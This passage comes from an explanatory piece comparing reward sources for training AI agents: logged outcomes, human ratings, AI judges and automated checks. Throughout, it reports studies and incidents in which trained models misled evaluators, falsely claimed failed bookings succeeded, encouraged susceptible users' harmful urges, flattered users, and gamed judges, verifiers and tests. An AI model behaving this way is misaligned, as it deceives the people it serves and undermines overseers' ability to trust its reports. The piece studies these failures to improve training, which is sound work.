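Selective publication can make a useless method look effective. Suppose 100 companies each train a model that makes no real difference, then run an A/B test with the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. About five will get a significant result by chance, and two or three of those will show an improvement. If only the companies with improvements publish, readers will see two or three successes and no failures. Chance is a smaller problem for a company with Intercom's traffic, which can measure tiny differences precisely, but the company can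 still choose which client, rival model or measure to feature.

Descriptions of mistakes are probably the most reliable parts of these accounts, because a company has less reason to invent them. Cursor gained little by describing its broken tool calls, and Reid volunteered that slower answers raise Intercom's main measure of success. But Cursor described its two reward hacks after correcting them, and its account can't include any that its engineers haven't noticed.

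## How outcome training compares with training on feedback

Intercom's reward combines a predicted ticket outcome with judgments from other language models, and a company can also use people's ratings or repeatable automated checks. KTO and GRPO take a number for each attempt, and the same number leads to the same update whether it came from a ticket status, a customer's thumbs-up, a judge model or a software test. The sources differ in how the number is produced, and so in what an agent can do to raise it.

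### One message, four rewards

Suppose the refund agent calls the payment tool and gets an error, but still tells the customer that \$40 is on its way. The customer can't see the error, clicks thumbs-up and stops writing. The rating is 1, and so is the logged outcome until the customer notices the missing money. A judge model that reads only the messages will probably approve the reply too. A judge that also reads the tool's output should reject it, and a program that compares the message with the payment record will return 0.

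The ranking can also go the other way. If the agent pays the refund correctly but reveals another customer's address, the payment check returns 1 and the ticket stays closed, but a careful human rater would mark the reply down.

| | Logged outcome | Human rating | AI judge | Verifiable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what judges | Nobody directly; business systems record what people did next | A customer or a paid rater | Another language model | A program |
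| What they can see | Effects that reach a database | The reply, and sometimes the records behind it | Whatever the prompt includes | The final state, such as files, payments or test results |
| Delay | Minutes to a year | Seconds to days | Seconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Density | One label for most attempts | Sparse from customers; paid raters can label any reply | Any reply or single step | Every attempt that the program can test |
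| Cost | Cheap to collect, but real customers bear the mistakes | Nearly free from customers, expensive from experts | Computing time | Expensive to build, cheap to run |
| Whose interest it measures | Usually the company's | The rater's, or that of whoever wrote the rating guidelines | That of whoever wrote the judge's instructions | That of whoever wrote the test |
| Typical cheating | Making customers give up | Flattery and convincing errors | Padding and other features the judge likes | Looking up the answer or editing the test |

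Clicks and reactions fall between outcomes and opinions. A click on an ad, the reward used to train AdLlama, is an action, but the person takes it before seeing the product, so it mostly reflects what the ad led them to expect. A heart on a chatbot's reply is a logged opinion. A code edit that survives for a month is much closer to an outcome, because the programmer has had time to run it and a reason to remove it if it failed.

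### Raters who approved wrong answers

The clearest comparison of human ratings with a check of the answers is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of such arguments. Then 35 paid evaluators, who had the passage and three minutes per question, decided whether the model was right.

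Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0 percent of the old answers and 65.1 percent of the new ones. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model had become better at inventing evidence, quoting selectively and keeping its argument consistent. Training with a second reward model, built from users' comparisons of chatbots on the website ChatbotArena, had a similar effect.

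In a parallel programming experiment, training also increased false approvals, from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The researchers had noticed that evaluators usually tried only two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Because this reward didn't come from human ratings, the result is better evidence about weak checks than about human feedback.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, using the answer key for the passages and the full set of tests for the programs. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose far less than before. But the question-answering model's explanations were mostly unconvincing, because the training didn't reward good ones, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

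The models in these experiments are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such passages, but those mistakes are probably harder to spot in three minutes.

### Ratings given after the consequences

Raters can also go wrong by judging too early. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while the customer could only ask about them. In one version of the training, a simulated customer compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, the customer first learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the customers and the outcomes of their purchases. The researchers trained both versions with PPO and with DPO, so they could change the timing of the label while keeping the optimizer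 the same.

Two hundred people then shopped with the trained assistants, half with each. At the end of the chat, they gave almost the same average rating out of 5 to the assistant trained on immediate ratings (3.74) and the one trained with hindsight (3.69). After the buyers learned what they had bought, the first assistant's average fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 percent for the first and 23 percent for the second.

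An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant can raise that expectation by lying. A rating given in hindsight also reflects facts that the lie cannot change, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the simulated consequences are sometimes wrong, as long as the assistant's wording does not influence the errors.

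The experiment compares early opinions with late ones, so it does not directly compare opinions with outcomes. Its consequences were also easy to simulate because they depended on a few known features, whereas the retailer has real consequences. The retailer could send its satisfaction survey after the money should have arrived instead of at the end of the chat, though it would wait longer for replies and probably get fewer.

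### Users who reward what they want to hear

An important difference between customers and paid raters is that the agent talks directly to the customer who will judge it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored what this makes possible by using KTO to train Llama-3-8B over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users.

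One of their tasks closely resembles the refund example. The agent tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of booking. In another task, users described harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward encouragement, the agent learned to recognize those users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

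Standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, often showed no change. The researchers tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The agent stopped lying about bookings but began steering users away from booking, which looked less suspicious. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests and so made the model look safer than it was.

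A program that checked the agent's claims against the booking system would catch the lies too, and would cost less than a veto model. It would also miss the steering, because an agent that makes no booking and claims none has made no false claim.

No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues chose tasks where they expected trouble. The experiments show that an agent can learn to target susceptible people, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary product.

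### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

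The tests before release had generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Their response was weak evidence, since OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for earning those ratings.

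OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no comparison with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release even when the A/B results look good.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) has since analysed the problem mathematically, treating sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. Even a tiny preference for such endorsements can have a large effect if it is consistent. Suppose 20 percent of a model's drafts endorse the false belief, and the reward model scores those drafts just above all the others. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 drafts then yields an endorsement 59 percent of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring of 16 does so 97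 percent of the time.

Users can still judge a model's work well when they understand it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the open-weight Qwen models, describes training on conversations between a coding assistant and the company's senior engineers. A judge model inferred approval or rejection from what each engineer wrote next, and assessed whether any criticism was fair. Apart from the opening requests, 76.6 percent of the messages were neutral, 20.0 percent were negative and only 3.5 percent were positive. Training on these signals improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The engineers could read and run the code, so their complaints were often about whether it worked, but a customer waiting for a refund has much less information for judging a model's reply.

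### A live comparison at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tested different rewards on its own users. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a *generative recommender*, a model that picks the next video by generating a short code for it, much as a language model generates the next word. One version learned from a reward model that combines several goals into one score. Another learned directly from users' behaviour. A video earned +1 if its viewing time was in the top quarter, after an adjustment for its length and the user's habits, and −1 if the user marked it as disliked. Training ignored the remaining videos. A third version used both rewards.

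Compared with the company's previous recommender, watch time on the main Kuaishou app rose by 0.537 percent with the reward model, 0.610 percent with the raw signals and 0.118 percent with the mix. On the Lite version, it rose by 0.503 percent with the reward model and 0.172 percent with the raw signals, but fell by 0.398 percent with the mix. Total time spent in the app, which the team cares about most, rose by similar amounts with all three on the main app, between 0.27 and 0.30 percent. Comments on the main app rose by 15.5 percent with the reward model and 0.9 percent with the raw signals. The team gives no margins of error.

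These figures do not show that raw behaviour is a better reward. The reward model covered several goals and did better on comments and shares, while the raw signals mostly rewarded viewing time. The reward model was also at a disadvantage, because generating and scoring fresh recommendations required so many resources that the team could do it for only 1 percent of users. Both rewards concern how viewers behave, so the figures do not compare outcomes with opinions.

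The OneRec team argues that training on real behaviour avoids reward hacking. Real behaviour does remove the reward model's errors, but viewing time is only a proxy for satisfaction. When a version trained on the raw signals handled all the traffic in a test group, views of new videos with little history fell by 45 percent on the main app and 37 percent on Lite. The test did not isolate the cause, but a reward based on viewing time gives no weight to the people who upload new videos.

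Only some of this applies to agents. A recommender chooses among existing videos, one at a time, and gets a response within minutes. It can't invent a refund or misuse a tool, so the trial provides almost no evidence about honesty. The result about the source of the training data is more relevant. When the model trained only on videos that Kuaishou's older system had recommended, comments fell by 5.0 percent on the main app. When the data also included the model's own recommendations, but was about the same size, comments rose by 6.4 percent. This fits the laboratory evidence that a model learns more from its own attempts than from another system's records.

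### Newer judges and checks

AI judges are cheap enough to score every attempt. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that they can also accept a correct answer in a form that a rigid rule would reject. But models learn to exploit them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against ordinary judges scored steadily higher with those judges, while their scores from a separate, gold-standard judge began to fall.

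Giving the judge more to look at can help. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, judges that saw only the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models' code kept getting longer. The team then built a judge that opens each page in a browser, works through a planned list of clicks and other actions, and scores what happens. Models trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks, and the length of their code stayed stable. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) instead predicts which of a judge's known flaws a model will exploit, so that a company can reject a bad judge before training.

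Automated checks have loopholes too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied puzzles that ask for a general rule, and found models passing the checker without doing the reasoning the puzzles were meant to require. In 4.3 percent of attempts, Qwen's software agents retrieved the original fix for a bug instead of working one out. Those attempts passed the tests 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all attempts.

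None of these studies trained one agent on all four kinds of reward. The Qwen team used a different reward for each kind of task, so its results cannot be used to rank the rewards. KnownLieBench trained the same model on outcomes and on a judge's verdicts about lying, but most of the effects were too small to detect.

### The case for outcomes and the case for ratings

The best argument for training on outcomes is that an agent can't change them by persuading someone. An agent can convince a customer that \$40 is on its way, but that doesn't put the money in the customer's account. Outcomes also don't require anyone to be a good judge. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were fooled even though they earned a bonus for being right, whereas a programmer doesn't have to evaluate any code to notice that a website has crashed. Outcomes can also reveal facts that no rater knows,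 such as that kettles sent through one depot usually arrive broken.

This argument holds only for outcomes that the agent's words cannot change, such as a bank transfer. It does not apply to ticket status, which, like a thumbs-up, can depend on what the agent says.

Ratings can reflect rules that no business record contains. If the agent falsely tells a customer that refunds to cards are impossible, the customer may accept store credit and order again the next week, so every entry in the log is favourable. A rater who knows the refund rules can see the lie. Raters can also object when an agent mocks a complaint or treats people with foreign names more suspiciously, even if no customer protests. The retailer could add a column for dishonest replies to its database, but somebody would have to read and rate the replies to fill it in.

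A rater can also reject a disastrous reply before any customer receives it, whereas an agent trained on outcomes learns to avoid such a reply only after some customers have received it. But a rater who reads only the conversation would approve the agent's false claim that \$40 was on its way, just as the customer did.

### Ways of combining rewards

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, but it can fail without obvious signs. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1, training favours the honest reply when the thumbs-up weight is below 0.5 and the flattering reply when it is above 0.5. Han and colleagues recommend trying several weights, as they did with Meta's hearts. But a weight that works at first may stop working once the model finds replies that please people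 even more.

Another approach pays for quality only after an attempt has passed a check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a reward of this kind:

$$r=r_{\text{check}}+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{check}}>0\ \text{and}\ s_{\text{judge}}>\tau\big]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the reply passes the check and the judge's score $s_{\text{judge}}$ is above a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is the judge's average score on the training tasks, and $\alpha$ is the bonus for quality. In the refund example, the check would compare the agent's promises with the payment record, so a false promise would get no reward, however charming the message was. T-Tech's reward worked similarly, multiplying coverage by the share of supported claims.

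This combination does not always justify running a judge. The paper's own method, CALIF, uses no judge and beat the combined reward on 10 of 11 measures with one model and 7 of 11 with another. The judge-based rewards generally did better on response quality, but the researchers measured quality with the same instructions the judge had followed during training.

An organization can also combine a reward for the whole conversation with rewards for each turn. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) has a simulated customer score the whole conversation by whether the problem was solved and how the customer felt at the end, while a judge model scores each turn against the service rules. This gives the agent more detailed guidance than a single final label, although the "outcome" is still a simulated customer's opinion.

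For Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues rely mainly on annotators' comparisons of two replies. They discard some comparisons in which the replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to favor replies for these features. They train the chatbots on scores from a reward model that rates one reply at a time, but when they evaluate a new version they also use a second model that compares replies side by side, because a flaw that inflates the first model's scores may not affect the second.

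For its software agents, the Qwen team combined tests with a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and penalizes suspicious steps, such as opening the page that contains the original fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent checks new attempts for tricks that the monitor doesn't yet detect. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the agent solved without triggering the monitor rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent, while the share it solved using shortcuts that the monitor detected fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the monitor used in training also classified the solutions, and any trick it missed counted as a legitimate solution.

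The ordinary test score, which is the sum of the two shares, fell from 68.8 to 61.1 percent, so a company that compared the two agents by test score alone would have chosen the one that cheated.
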